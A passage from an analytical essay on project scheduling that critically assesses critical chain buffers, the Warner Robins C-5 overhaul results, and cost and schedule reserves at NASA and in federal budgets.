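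People may also learn to double their estimates, a concern that *Critical Chain: A New Project Management Paradigm or Old Wine in New Bottles?* (Lechler, Ronen and Stohr, 2005) cites from an earlier review of Goldratt's novel. If everyone who wants 10 days asks for 20, the halved estimates add up to 160 days, and the planner then adds a buffer.

Leach proposes removing the reason for padding. Managers would not criticize workers for exceeding an estimate if the workers started as soon as the work arrived, worked on nothing else and passed on the result at once. This could work, but only if workers believe they won't be criticized. Filiatrault and Peterson warn that workers will soon become discouraged if managers keep punishing them for missing estimates they have an even chance of missing.

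### Finding the critical chain

The critical path is the longest sequence of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. It can be shorter than the project itself if two tasks need the same person. Suppose a programmer needs 10 days for the bank connection, and a tester then needs 5 days to check it. The same programmer needs 8 days for the invoices, and an accountant then needs 4 days to check them. The critical path is 15 days, but the programmer can't do both jobs at once. If the connection comes first, the project takes 10 + 8 + 4 = 22 days, and these three tasks form the critical chain. If the invoices come first, the project takes 8 + 10 + 5 = 23 days, and the critical chain is different.

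Wiest (1964) had already described such a chain in *Some Properties of Schedules for Large Projects with Limited Resources* and called it a "critical sequence".

In larger projects, the best order of tasks is hard to find, and planners rely on software that may not find it. Herroelen, Leus and Demeulemeester (2001), in *Critical Chain Project Scheduling*, scheduled a project of seven tasks with an exact method and three commercial programs. The exact method and one program produced schedules of seven periods, while the other two programs produced schedules of eight and nine. A company that added a buffer of half the schedule's length would have promised delivery in 11 to 14 periods, depending on the schedule it used. The programs also identified different critical chains.

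Goldratt considers such differences unimportant, claiming that they are less than half of the project buffer. Here, the difference was two periods, about half of the buffer, so the claim is doubtful even for a tiny project.

### How large should the project buffer be?

The planner puts the project buffer at the end of the critical chain and promises the customer the date on which the buffer ends. Goldratt's rule makes the buffer half as long as the chain, so the sixteen tasks get a buffer of 40 days and a promised date of day 120. For a simple chain, this rule always gives a schedule three quarters as long as the original plan.

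The root-sum-of-squares rule uses the difference D between the safe and the shortened estimate of each task:

buffer = √(D₁² + D₂² + … + Dₙ²).

In the example, each D is 5 days, so the buffer is √(16 × 25), or 20 days, and the promised date is day 100.

| Tasks in the chain | Original plan | Chain after the cut | Half-length buffer | Root-sum-of-squares buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 5 days | 2.5 days | 5 days |
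| 4 | 40 days | 20 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 16 | 160 days | 80 days | 40 days | 20 days |
| 64 | 640 days | 320 days | 160 days | 40 days |

The half-length rule adds 2.5 days to the buffer for each extra task, however many tasks there already are. The other rule is the pooling formula with a correlation of zero, so quadrupling the number of tasks only doubles the buffer.

The half-length and root-sum-of-squares rules give the same buffer for a chain of four tasks, the number in Leach's illustration of pooling. For shorter chains, the root-sum-of-squares buffer is larger. *Critical chain buffer sizing* (Tenera, 2008) compared the rules on computer-generated projects of 30 to 120 tasks. A version of the half-length rule generally gave the largest project buffers, but in the smaller projects the root-sum-of-squares rule gave larger buffers on average for the side chains, probably because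 side chains tend to be short.

The protection these buffers provide depends on how task durations vary. The next table assumes lognormal task durations with a median of 5 days and a 90% estimate of 10 days. In the last column, part of this variation comes from a factor shared by the whole project, with a standard deviation of 30%, while each task's total uncertainty stays the same.

| Promised date for sixteen tasks | Chance of meeting it, independent tasks | Chance of meeting it, shared factor |
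|---|---|---|
| Day 80 (no buffer) | 17% | 38% |
| Day 100 (root-sum-of-squares) | 73% | 66% |
| Day 120 (half-length) | 97% | 84% |
| Day 160 (original plan) | Over 99% | 97% |

Each task has a 50% chance of taking no more than 5 days, but sixteen independent tasks have only a 17% chance of taking no more than 80 days in total. The chain's median is longer than the sum of the task medians because task durations have a long right tail. The average task takes 5.8 days and the average chain 93, so the average project uses 13 days of its buffer. With 64 tasks, a schedule buffered by the root-sum-of-squares rule ends on day 360, but the average project takes 370 days. Herroelen and Leus therefore recommend scheduling with means instead of the medians Goldratt prefers.

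They also criticize a common justification for the root-sum-of-squares rule, which treats the gap between a task's average and its 90% estimate as two standard deviations. For lognormal tasks, they find the gap is typically between 0.05 and 1.5 standard deviations. In this example it is 1.25, so even a plan that uses means gives 89% confidence rather than the intended 98%.

Goldratt's rule sets the buffer at half the project's length. Herroelen and Leus prefer the root-sum-of-squares rule, because Goldratt's could give a two-year project a year-long buffer and lose the company the contract to a competitor. Trietsch considers Goldratt's rule better, since the same bias often affects all of a project's estimates, but recommends a fixed amount plus a fraction of the project's length. Unlike Goldratt's one half, both would be calculated from past records and from the costs of finishing early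 and late.

Trietsch has the stronger case on long chains, given the evidence that tasks in the same project vary together. Leach also moved in this direction in *Schedule and cost buffer sizing* (2003), which recommends allowing for the tendency of projects to overrun their estimates.

### Protecting the chain from side tasks

A feeding buffer goes where a side chain joins the critical chain. Suppose the accountant also needs the customer records, which a clerk can tidy up in 6 days. The accountant is due to start on day 18, so the clerk could start as late as day 12. With a feeding buffer of half the side chain's length, or 3 days, the clerk starts on day 9.

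A late start delays spending, reduces the work people must redo if the plan changes, and leaves the clerk little slack to waste. Ordinary schedules contain slack too, but Leach (2001) points out in *Putting quality in project risk management, part 2* that the amount depends on how the tasks happen to fit together. A side chain may have three weeks to spare or none, regardless of its risks.

Adding feeding buffers can create new conflicts, because moving a side chain earlier may require people who are busy then. In an example from Herroelen and colleagues, a 17-period schedule grew by almost half when they added three feeding buffers and moved the side chains earlier by hand. It stayed at 17 periods when they treated the buffers as tasks and rescheduled everything around the same critical chain.

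Sometimes a feeding buffer is so long that the side chain would have to start before the critical chain. Some advocates would then delay the critical chain. Trietsch advises starting both at once and enlarging the project buffer if necessary, because delaying the critical chain is certain to lose time, while starting both at once only risks losing the same amount or less.

A resource buffer is usually just a warning to someone who will soon be needed on the critical chain. The programmer might tell the accountant a few days before the invoices are ready. But if the accountant is still busy when the invoices arrive, someone has to wait or the accountant has to drop the other job. Herroelen and Leus note that dropping it would mean switching between tasks, which the method forbids.

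### Working without deadlines

Once work begins, only the first task in each chain has a fixed start date, though external suppliers may need dates too. People on later tasks start as soon as the work arrives, finish it without switching to another task and pass it on immediately. Individual tasks have no due dates.

| Loss | Steps that address it |
|---|---|
| Slow work | Short estimates leave less time to fill, and there is no due date to work toward |
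| Late starts | People start when work arrives, and side chains have little slack |
| Hidden earliness | People pass on finished work at once, and warnings help the next person to be ready |
| Duplicated margins | One project buffer replaces the separate margins on the critical chain |

In the example of sixteen tasks, prompt handovers can matter more than the size of the buffer. If the durations vary as in the table above but nobody hands over work before day 10 of a task, the project takes 165 days on average. If everyone hands over work as soon as it is finished, the average is 93 days. The buffer changes the promised date but saves no working time by itself. Heptinstall, who teaches project management at the University of Birmingham, complains that most academic research on the method studies optimal schedules and buffer sizes and overlooks how people carry out the work. The calculation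 suggests that this omission is serious.

The ban on switching between tasks needs exceptions. Trietsch gives the example of a manager who is partway through a long task when three projects need preliminary approval. If the task takes 20 days and each approval takes half a day, stopping to give the approvals delays the task by a day and a half, while finishing the task first could hold up all three projects for weeks.

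### When to act on a delay

Managers track the project by asking how many days each current task still needs and calculating how much of the buffer the delays will use. Leach divides the buffer into thirds. Managers do nothing while the delays stay within the first third, plan a response when they reach the second, and carry it out when they reach the last.

Suppose the first eight of the sixteen tasks take 50 days instead of 40. The 10-day delay uses a quarter of the 40-day buffer, so the manager does nothing. Under the other sizing rule, the same delay would use half of the 20-day buffer, and the manager would start planning. Trietsch objects that if the buffer's size is arbitrary, so is the fraction used. The thresholds are also badly placed for a plan that uses medians, because an average project uses about 13 days, almost two thirds of the 20-day buffer, even if nothing unusual happens.

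A 10-day delay also means something different after two tasks than after fifteen. Herroelen and colleagues suggest recalculating the project buffer as work proceeds to reflect the remaining uncertainty. Leach also recommends watching the trend and acting if four successive readings move in the same direction.

Feeding buffers can give no warning that the critical chain is late. Herroelen and colleagues describe a project in which one resource does three tasks in turn, the last on the critical chain. A small delay to the first task pushes back the other two. No more than a third of either feeding buffer is used up, so managers see no reason to act, although the critical chain is already late.

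### Should the critical chain stay fixed?

Goldratt and Leach want managers to keep the same critical chain throughout the project, except after a very serious disruption. But the tasks that determine the project's finish date can change. Suppose the programmer finishes the bank connection on day 6 instead of day 10, and the invoices on day 12. The clerk still starts on day 9 as planned and finishes the records on day 15, so the accountant waits three days for them. No buffer shows a problem, because everyone is on time or early. A manager who had updated the plan on day 6 would have told the clerk to start at once.

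Leach replies that managers who react to every random variation make things worse. He compares them to someone who drops marbles through a funnel at a target and moves the funnel after each miss. If the errors are independent, moving the funnel by the full distance of the last miss adds that error, reversed, to the next one, which doubles the variance of the misses.

Herroelen and colleagues answer that a project is not a series of identical drops. A delay changes which work remains and who is free to do it, so it provides information that a missed marble does not. Regularly updating the schedule shortened projects in simulations by Herroelen and Leus. But with each new plan, suppliers may have to change their dates and people may lose confidence in the schedule. It seems sensible to update when the likely gain outweighs these drawbacks, as in the case of the clerk, and not after every small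 delay.

### Several projects at once

When projects share people, the planner looks for the scarcest resource, which the method's advocates call the drum because it sets the pace. The planner ranks the projects, schedules the drum's work on them one after another, and fits the rest of each project around those dates.

Suppose two projects each need the same security tester for 10 days. The first has the tester from day 30 to day 40. The planner leaves a 5-day gap, called a capacity buffer, in case the first test runs late, and books the tester for the second project from day 45. The second project needs 20 days of work before its test, and the planner adds a 5-day drum buffer in case that work runs late, so the project starts on day 20. If it started on day 0, the finished work would wait 25 days for the tester.

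Leach illustrates the possible gain with three identical projects. Ending the switching between projects cuts each task from 90 days to 30, and halving the estimate cuts it to 15. The last project's planned finish moves from May 1999 to late August 1998. These planned dates depend on both assumed reductions being right.

The scarcest resource is often hard to identify, and Herroelen and Leus point out that it can change with each new project or schedule. If the tester's work becomes easier and the accountant falls behind, a plan that staggers projects around the tester will send the accountant too much work. Trietsch also sees no need to plan a special buffer in front of a busy resource, because a queue will form there anyway. He thinks it is enough to allow for the waiting time.

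## What critical chain scheduling has achieved in practice

The best-documented use of critical chain scheduling is at Warner Robins, a US Air Force depot in Georgia that overhauls the C-5 Galaxy, the Air Force's largest transport aircraft. The depot introduced the method in 2005. By early 2006, an overhaul that had averaged about 240 days took 160, and the number of C-5s in work at once had fallen from 13 to 7. *Warner Robins Air Logistics Center Streamlines Aircraft Repair and Overhaul* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2007) reports that the change took eight months, needed no extra resources and returned five aircraft to service.

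*Critical chain project management* (Grant and Gergely, 2012) reports that the planners followed Goldratt's rules for cutting estimates and sizing buffers, and put feeding buffers on 120 side chains. The rules turn a 240-day estimate for an overhaul into 120 days of work plus a 60-day buffer, so the overhaul is promised in 180 days. If it takes 160, it uses two thirds of the buffer and finishes 20 days early.

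Accounts of the improvement differ. Quality Digest's *Flying Success* gives the 240-day baseline. INFORMS, the professional society that gave the project its top award in 2006, puts it at 250 days in *Warner Robins Air Logistics Center*, and adds that lean methods, which aim to remove wasted steps, had already brought the depot down from 360 days. The number of aircraft in work fell from 12 or 13 to 6, 7 or 8, depending on the account.

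The 160-day figure also rested on a short track record. Housman's *C-5 team pushes planes to warfighters faster* reported at the time that one aircraft left in February 2006 after 159 days, 12 days faster than the depot's previous best. Managers said they would keep to about 160 days from then on. Comparing a new best time with an old average would exaggerate the gain.

Nobody compared the depot with a similar one that kept its old methods. The people reporting the results also had reasons to want the project to succeed. Birdsong's *2006 Franz Edelman award goes to WR-ALC* lists four presenters of the winning entry: two depot managers, a professor who had worked on the project, and a vice president of Realization Technologies, which supplied the scheduling software.

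Other things changed at the same time. Housman describes a lean workshop in March 2005 at which staff found that some engine-cover parts were easier to make than to repair, which ended a recurring wait for parts. In a talk about the project, the depot's director, Kenneth Percell, explains that mechanics had belonged to teams with their own fixed tasks. Under the new system, they joined shared pools and went to whichever task was using up the most buffer. This also pooled risk, by sharing labour across aircraft. If one aircraft had unexpected corrosion, mechanics could move to it from another that did not need them that week.

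### Fewer aircraft in the hangar

The fall in the number of aircraft could explain most of the fall in repair time, with no help from the buffers. Little's law, a basic result about queues, relates the two:

average number in work = number finished per day × average days in work.

If the depot held 13 aircraft at a time for 240 days each, it would finish about 20 a year. At 160 days each, it would finish about 18 a year with 8 aircraft in the depot, or about 16 with 7. The depot kept each C-5 for less time, but if these figures are typical, it did not overhaul more of them a year than before.

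Mechanics can finish each aircraft sooner by working on fewer at once. Housman reports that the newer model, the C-5B, needed about 34,000 hours of work. Over 240 days, that is 142 hours a day, so 13 such aircraft would occupy the mechanics for about 1,840 hours a day. If the same mechanics work on only eight aircraft, each receives 230 hours a day and is ready in 148 days. With seven aircraft, it takes 129 days. These reductions do not depend on faster work, shorter estimates or shared buffers.

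The calculation assumes that more mechanics can work on one aircraft without getting in each other's way, and that parts arrive sooner. Neither assumption is fully true, so the real gain from having fewer aircraft was probably smaller than calculated. But the calculated gain is larger than the whole reported improvement, which leaves plenty of room for error. The head of C-5 production also credited having fewer aircraft, which let him assign more of his technicians to each one.

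Critical chain scheduling includes limiting the number of projects, so the method still deserves some credit. But an organization can limit its projects without changing anyone's safety margin. Grant and Gergely describe a simulation of an organization with several projects, in which Cohen and colleagues (2004) compared buffer management with other ways of controlling work, including keeping the number of projects in progress constant. Some of these alternatives did as well as buffer management, and sometimes better.

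The financial benefit is also less clear than it looks. INFORMS says the work saves taxpayers $50 million a year, but Srinivasan and colleagues describe the gain, $49.8 million, as extra revenue for a military transport fund, which earns money by carrying goods for the armed forces. Much of that revenue would therefore come from other parts of the government.

### The depot after 2006

The short repair times did not last. *Full MSG-3 implementation signals end to legacy PDM* (Crenshaw, 2011) reports that a record 17 C-5s were at the depot in October 2009. The later figures in the table come from *C-5 due date performance 100 percent on time for 4th consecutive year* (Gordon) and *559th AMXS earns Robert T. Mason Award for Depot Maintenance Excellence* (Mather, 2025).

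| Period | Days per overhaul | Aircraft in work |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change in 2005 | About 240 | 13 |
| Early 2006 | About 160 | 7 |
| Fiscal year 2011 | About 420 | 12 |
| Fiscal year 2015 | About 280 | 4 |
| Fiscal year 2022 | 908 | Not given |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 491 | Not given |

The aircraft needed far more work as they aged, so these figures don't prove that the method stopped working. In *Depot Nightmares* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010), a technician recalls that his section used to replace about 25 parts on each C-5 and says it now replaces 50 or more. Gordon reports that by 2015 a typical overhaul took 70,000 hours of labour. That is 250 hours a day over 280 days, compared with about 213 hours a day for a C-5B finished in 160 days. By this measure, the depot was working on each aircraft slightly faster in 2015 than in 2006.

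The delays of 2022 are too long to explain this way. At 213 hours a day, 908 days would be 193,000 hours of labour. Goonan's *Robins maintenance pros annihilate workflow, set record* describes a later C-5 that needed 82,000 hours, including a lot of unplanned work, and left maintenance in under 240 days. Lack of parts was one cause of the worst delays. Sullivan's *The C-5 'Drive to 55'* quotes a supply manager who says that, in a fleet of 52 aircraft, a particular part may be needed only once in four or eight years. A project buffer of ordinary size would not cover the wait for a part that nobody stocks.

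Having few aircraft in work did not guarantee a quick overhaul either. In 2015, the number in work was the lowest in the table, but overhauls took 280 days. By then the Air Force had adopted a management system called Art of the Possible, which also aims to find constraints and limit the number of aircraft in work. The first edition of its handbook appeared in 2014, eight years before the depot's overhaul time reached 908 days.

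On-time rates can hide such delays. Gordon reports that the depot delivered every C-5 on time for four years in a row, while overhauls took 280 days or more. GAO's *Air Force Readiness* (2026) found that, between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, 83% of C-5s finished after their original target dates, by a median of 376 days. Air Force depots often revised the target after finishing the work. The Warner Robins depot changed it to match the actual number of days for 34% of its delayed aircraft of all types.

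The depot also planned to use critical chain on a smaller transport aircraft, the C-130, and reduce the number being worked on at once from 24 to 15. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Robins Extends C-5 Process to C-130* mentions a goal of cutting the usual 180 days by 30%, and says that some maintainers were unhappy with the new process. Forecasts of $248 million in extra work by 2009 depended on such plans, so they are not evidence of what the method achieved.

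### Planned savings and achieved savings

Few studies have carefully examined real use. Grant and Gergely found 38 peer-reviewed articles on critical chain published from 1997 to 2009, and only two examined a real implementation in reasonable depth. One was the Warner Robins paper. The other studied a maintenance shutdown at a power plant in an Italian oil refinery, where tasks took less time and the schedule needed fewer changes than in a similar shutdown the year before. But the crew also had another year of practice, and a single earlier shutdown is a weak basis for comparison.

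More recent research has the same gap. *Systematic Review on the Use of CCPM in Project Management* (Martins et al., 2025) covers 62 studies published since 2014. Of these, 41 used modelling or simulation, 13 were case studies, one was a survey, and the remaining seven were mostly theoretical. Even some of the case studies report reductions in planned rather than actual project duration.

| Case in the review | Comparison | Type of saving |
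|---|---|---|
| A construction company's project | 151 days, against 187 planned by the ordinary method | Achieved |
| Projects at a Brazilian toolmaker | 17.1% less time than planned | Achieved |
| A construction schedule | 379 days, against 432 in the existing schedule | Planned |
| Structural work planned with building-design software | 293 days, against 432 | Modelled |

In the third case, the saving and the total buffer are both 53 days. The project would finish 53 days early only if it used none of its buffer, and on the original date if it used all of it. A manager could produce the same saving in any padded schedule by relabelling 53 days of task time as buffer.

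The achieved savings are better evidence, but they are measured against each project's plan rather than what would otherwise have happened. If the 187-day plan contained a lot of padding, an ordinary team might also have finished early. If the company's projects usually overran, the true gain was more than 36 days.

A survey of 79 innovative Brazilian companies found a positive link between critical chain practices and performance in developing new products. The link may exist only because well-run companies are more likely to adopt these practices.

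### Testing the rules by simulation

In a simulation, researchers can change one rule at a time, which is hard in a working depot. Herroelen and Leus used 110 standard test projects with 7 to 50 tasks and up to three types of shared resource. They drew task durations from lognormal distributions with standard deviations between 75% and 125% of the mean, a realistic range according to the field data in the first section. They tested five choices with two options each, and ran every project five times under each of the 32 combinations, for a total of 17,600 runs.

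| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Reschedule with an exact method or a simple priority rule | The exact method made projects 4.45% shorter |
| Half-length or root-sum-of-squares buffers | The half-length rule could promise far too late a date, especially in large projects |
| Keep the critical chain's tasks in series or let the order change | Keeping them in series made projects longer, especially large ones |
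| Hold the first tasks until their planned start or let them begin early | Little effect on project length |
| Update the schedule at every decision or only when a buffer runs out | Frequent updates made projects clearly shorter if the chain stayed in series |

Herroelen and Leus also measured how long work waited between tasks. Starting the first tasks later reduced this waiting by 2.69%, while the exact scheduling method reduced it by 8.76%. So within a single project, better scheduling reduced unfinished work more than late starts did. We can't infer much from this about Warner Robins, where several projects competed for the same people.

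The experiment supports the general idea of a protected schedule but not the advice to stick to one critical chain. It cannot test the main claim for critical chain scheduling, that it changes how people work, because the simulated workers never pad an estimate or hide an early finish. It also treats task durations as independent, which makes small buffers look safer than they are.

Other simulations have compared critical chain with ordinary critical path scheduling. Grant and Gergely cite one by Budd and Cooper (2005), which found a significant time saving when an organization applies critical chain properly. That condition matters because if a model assumes that workers waste their margins under critical path scheduling but pass work on promptly under critical chain, the assumption itself guarantees that critical chain will be faster.

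### When there is no padding to remove

Trietsch and Baker conclude that critical chain scheduling would have failed in all the field examples they studied. They call it "reckless" to halve estimates before adding a buffer unless the estimates are pessimistic, and in their data the estimates were often optimistic.

Suppose a project is estimated at 100 days but takes 120. Under Goldratt's rule, the planner promises to finish by day 75, so the project is 45 days late instead of 20. To keep the promise, the team would have to cut the actual duration by 38%, slightly more than the reported gain at Warner Robins, where managers could also take aircraft out of the hangar.

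This judgement is based on past records, and none of these projects used critical chain. Their teams might have worked faster if they had handed over work as soon as they finished it and stopped switching between jobs. Two projects in the family of five took much less time than estimated and might have met a shortened date. But a planner cannot count on such gains before seeing them, and a company whose estimates are already too low has no margin to move into a buffer.

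The method probably suits some kinds of project better than others. The work list for a C-5 overhaul is mostly fixed in advance, and the plane passes through several workshops that also serve other aircraft. In 2005, the Air Force was at war and everyone involved wanted the aircraft back. Prompt handovers and clear priorities are valuable in these conditions. A single team working full time on a new product has fewer handovers to speed up, and its busiest member may limit progress more than the longest chain of tasks does. The team may also gain more by choosing better features than by finishing a fixed list sooner. Grant and Gergely point out that both of their real cases were large maintenance operations, which resemble factories more than design projects.

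### Success stories

Advocates can point to many satisfied users. The UK's Association for Project Management (APM) published a guide to critical chain in October 2024, based on nearly four years of experience at the defence company BAE Systems. According to APM's article *Critical Chain: why isn't it much more common?*, the guide cites a study in which projects became 39% shorter on average. A contributor to the guide, who wrote the article, has discussed the method with more than a hundred project professionals and says they all reported similar improvements.

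Unanimous success is a reason for caution, because people are more likely to publish good results than bad ones (publication bias), and an advocate looking for users will find it harder to locate companies that gave up. Suppose 100 companies adopt a method that has no effect, and each company's average project time changes by chance, with a standard deviation of 20%. If only the companies whose projects became at least 20% shorter report their results, there will be about 16 success stories, with an average reduction of about 30%.

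Companies are also more likely to try something new after a bad year. The following year is often better whatever they do, because exceptional delays rarely repeat exactly.

One of APM's examples suggests that the buffer may not be the most important part of critical chain. A landscape gardener in California with 25 projects under way adopted three of the guide's ten rules, without scheduling software or formal progress reports. Within a year, he completed 50% more projects with the same employees, and the average project took half as long. By Little's law, he would have had about 19 projects under way. If his figures are right, the work must also have become more productive, because a reduction from 25 to 19 cannot by itself explain such a large change. The article attributes the benefits of critical chain more to how people carry out and control the work than to the schedule.

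### What a fair trial would compare

Researchers could separate the effects by randomly assigning similar teams to one of four ways of working.

| | Usual number of projects at once | Fewer projects at once |
|---|---|---|
| Margins inside tasks | Ordinary management | Limit on projects only |
| Shared buffer | Buffer only | Both changes |

If teams that limited their projects and used a shared buffer did no better than teams that only limited their projects, the buffer would have added nothing. All four groups would need the same training in prompt handovers, or the researchers would have to test the effect of that training separately.

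Researchers should measure a project's duration from the date the customer is ready, because limiting the number of active projects can simply make customers wait longer for work to start. A C-5 aircraft can fly while it waits for a place in the depot, so keeping it out of the hangar is a real gain, but a family that wants a new kitchen gains nothing if the builder starts two months later and finishes on the same day. Researchers should also record completed projects, labour, cost and defects, and compare finish dates with targets that nobody can revise afterwards. They should include teams that abandon the method in the results.

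A talk about fighter aircraft maintenance, published by the international body for Goldratt's methods, reports that on-time performance rose from 40% to 95%. It also warns that, unless managers remain committed, people gradually stop following the rules and the number of aircraft in work rises again. A trial of critical chain scheduling should therefore last several years.

The experiment would also have to be large. If project times have a standard deviation of 30% of their mean, researchers need about 36 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Four groups would require 144 projects, or eight years of work for a depot that finishes 18 aircraft a year. Since a limit on the number of active projects affects every project that shares the same workers, researchers would have to assign whole depots or departments to each group, which would require even more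 projects.

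## Contingency reserves, management reserves and who may spend them

Projects pool money as well as time, usually in two reserves. A contingency reserve covers risks that the team has identified, and the project manager normally controls it. A management reserve covers risks that nobody has identified, and only someone above the project manager can release it. The cost baseline, the approved budget against which the organization measures spending, includes the contingency reserve but not the management reserve.

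### A budget with two layers

Suppose a company expects to spend $800,000 on replacing its billing system, and the team has listed three risks.

| Risk | Probability | Cost if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's documentation is wrong | 30% | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Staff have to clean up customer records by hand | 50% | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| The system fails its security test | 20% | $100,000 | $20,000 |

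The simplest way to size the contingency reserve is to add up the expected costs, which gives $80,000. If the risks are unrelated, that is enough 56% of the time. A reserve of $100,000 is enough 75% of the time, and $160,000 is enough 94% of the time. Covering every risk in full would take $260,000. The company settles on $100,000, so the baseline is $900,000.

The management reserve can't be calculated this way, because nobody can give a probability to a risk that isn't on the list. Companies often use a percentage of the baseline, ideally based on what surprises cost in earlier projects. Here it is 10%, or $90,000.

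Halfway through, the customer records do need cleaning, and the project manager moves $60,000 from the contingency reserve to that task. Later, a new tax rule requires a different kind of invoice, and the change costs $50,000. Nobody had listed this risk, so the project manager has to ask the sponsor, the executive who pays for the project. The sponsor agrees and moves the money from the management reserve into the baseline.

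| Thousands of dollars | At the start | After cleaning the records | After the tax rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned work | 800 | 860 | 910 |
| Contingency reserve | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Cost baseline | 900 | 900 | 950 |
| Management reserve | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| Total budget | 990 | 990 | 990 |

If the project costs $950,000, it matches its new baseline but is $50,000 over the original one. A company that keeps only the latest baseline will forget the overrun and make its next management reserve too small.

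Whether a risk counts as identified depends on what people choose to write down. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA’s Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015) describes a satellite, OCO-2, that replaced one lost in 2009 when its Taurus XL rocket failed. NASA planned to launch the replacement on a Taurus XL too, yet the project's first risk analysis left out the rocket. In 2011 another Taurus XL failed with a different satellite on board, and OCO-2 had to change rockets. Its planned cost rose from $350 million to $468 million, and its planned launch slipped by two years. The auditors thought the team should have included the risk. Managers can also list too many risks, since each doubtful one they add increases the money they control.

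### How NASA divides its reserves

NASA splits its reserves by confidence level instead of by type of risk. It calls them unallocated future expenses, meaning costs it expects but can't yet assign to a particular part of a project. The rules are in NPR 7120.5F, which GAO's *NASA* (2026) still lists as the governing policy for NASA's space flight projects. Before it starts building, a project with a life-cycle cost above $250 million needs a joint cost and schedule confidence level, which is the probability that it will finish both within budget and on time.

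Analysts calculate the joint level by attaching costs, uncertainties and known risks to the project's schedule, simulating it thousands of times, and finding the share of runs that meet both the cost and time limits. When 80% of runs meet each limit, the joint level would be 64% if cost and time were unrelated. It is usually higher because a late project has to pay its staff for longer.

NASA budgets projects at the 70% level but only has to fund them at the 50% level or above. The smaller amount goes into the Management Agreement, a kind of contract with the project manager, which includes reserves the manager controls. The larger amount is the Agency Baseline Commitment, the figure NASA gives Congress. Senior officials can approve lower levels if they justify them in writing.

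The mission directorate, the part of NASA responsible for a whole field such as science, holds the difference and can move it between projects. NASA deliberately centralized this money. According to the National Academies' *Powering Science* (2017), headquarters had previously kept little in reserve and passed most of the money down to the organizations running the projects.

The central layer is meant partly for unknown risks, like an ordinary management reserve. But its size comes from a simulation of mostly known risks, so a project that overlooks a large risk also gets too small a central reserve.

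Suppose ten similar spacecraft each have a 50% chance of costing no more than $500 million and a 70% chance of costing no more than $580 million. The total budget is $5.8 billion, of which each project receives $500 million and the directorate holds the other $800 million. If the costs are lognormal and independent, the total has about an 89% chance of covering all ten. With a correlation of 0.3, the chance is about 76%. Without the central reserve, the ten project budgets combined, $5 billion, would be enough only about 35% of the time even if costs were independent, because each spacecraft's average cost is higher than its median.

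The NASA Office of Inspector General found that NASA had little basis beyond earlier practice for adopting the 70% level in 2009. Studies in 2012 concluded that the level was sound for a group of projects but might not suit a single-project program. Such a program has no other projects to draw savings from, and limits on transfers between appropriations make it hard to bring in money from elsewhere. At the 70% level, it still has a 30% chance of overrunning, but a higher level would tie up money that other projects could use.

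The largest overruns are too big for a pool of this kind to cover. GAO puts the development overrun of Orion, NASA's crew capsule for lunar missions, at about $3.5 billion on a baseline of $6.8 billion. This overrun is 73% of the net overrun of all 18 major projects in development. In its 2025 assessment, GAO found that three of 53 major projects accounted for almost half of all overruns since 2009.

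A separate confidence level for each program can also mislead when one mission needs several programs, such as a rocket, a capsule and a launch site. The mission has to wait for the slowest one, as with parallel tasks. In a later audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General recommended a formal analysis of the risks that arise when programs depend on one another.

### Has the policy worked?

Early results looked good. By August 2015, ten projects with a joint confidence analysis had launched. Five had exceeded their development budgets, but only two by more than 10%. In the decade before the policy, 17 of 20 projects had gone over budget, and costs had grown by an average of 53%.

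However, three of the ten were measured against budgets that NASA had already revised. One of these, the mission that took the Curiosity rover to Mars, finished 3% above its revised development budget but 83% above the one from 2006. The auditors also noted that most of the ten were smaller and simpler than the projects then under way.

*The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy* (Prince, 2019) found no sign that joint confidence analysis reduced growth in development costs. Prince, a cost manager at NASA, compared 13 missions that had the analysis with 25 that did not. Costs grew by an average of 28.0% in the first group and 27.5% in the second. Growth varied so much between missions that the comparison could have missed an improvement of 20 percentage points.

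Much of the disagreement comes from measuring cost growth from different starting points. The audit started from the agency's commitment, which includes the central reserve, while Prince started from the project's own estimate at an earlier design review. In one set of 13 missions that Prince measured both ways, costs grew 20.4% from the projects' estimates and 4.5% from the agency's commitments. So the policy seems to have made NASA's commitments more realistic, but there is little evidence that it made projects cheaper or improved the projects' own estimates.

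Lang, Hunt and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of policy changes on NASA science mission cost & schedule growth*, are more positive and conclude that the policy reduced both cost and schedule growth. The National Academies also report better cost performance across NASA's portfolio. The two findings are not independent, because Robert Bitten of the Aerospace Corporation co-authored the paper and also presented the corporation's results to the Academies' committee.

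A larger reserve does not by itself mean better cost control. A 2010 review by the National Academies lists several earlier studies that found no visible correlation between a project's planned reserve and its actual cost performance. Managers may give the largest reserves to the riskiest projects, so this doesn't show that reserves are useless.

The quality of the analysis varies too. The Inspector General's auditors examined nine projects in depth and found significant weaknesses in the analyses for five. Some teams had chosen a confidence level to match the estimate they already had. On LADEE, a small lunar orbiter, team members were so confident about their own parts of the work that they reported too few risks. An outside estimate then added $27 million and eight months to the planned commitment.

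### What happens to unspent money

If a NASA project doesn't need the centrally held part of its reserve, the directorate can give that money to another mission. Money that the project itself controls may stay with the project. For example, the IMAP space probe launched in September 2025, three months before its committed date, and GAO reports that the project moved $22.2 million of unused development reserves into its own operations. A little over half covered cost increases the project already knew about, and the rest was added to its operations reserve.

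In many organizations, unspent money expires at the end of the year. A department that doesn't know what it will need holds money back in the early months, then has to spend it quickly if the need never arises. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, tested this with US federal contracts. In the last week of the fiscal year, agencies spent 4.9 times their weekly average for the rest of the year, or almost 9% of annual contract spending.

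It can be sensible to delay a purchase until the money is clearly not needed for anything else. But an earlier version of *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* found that, across $130 billion of information technology spending, projects from the end of the year were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to have a quality rating below the central value.

Liebman and Mahoney studied one federal agency that could carry unused money for information technology into the next year. They found neither a year-end spike in this spending nor a drop in its quality. This fits the theory well, though a single agency may differ from the others in many ways. In their model, letting agencies carry money forward raised the value they got from it by up to 13%, and more limited versions of the rule achieved much of that gain.

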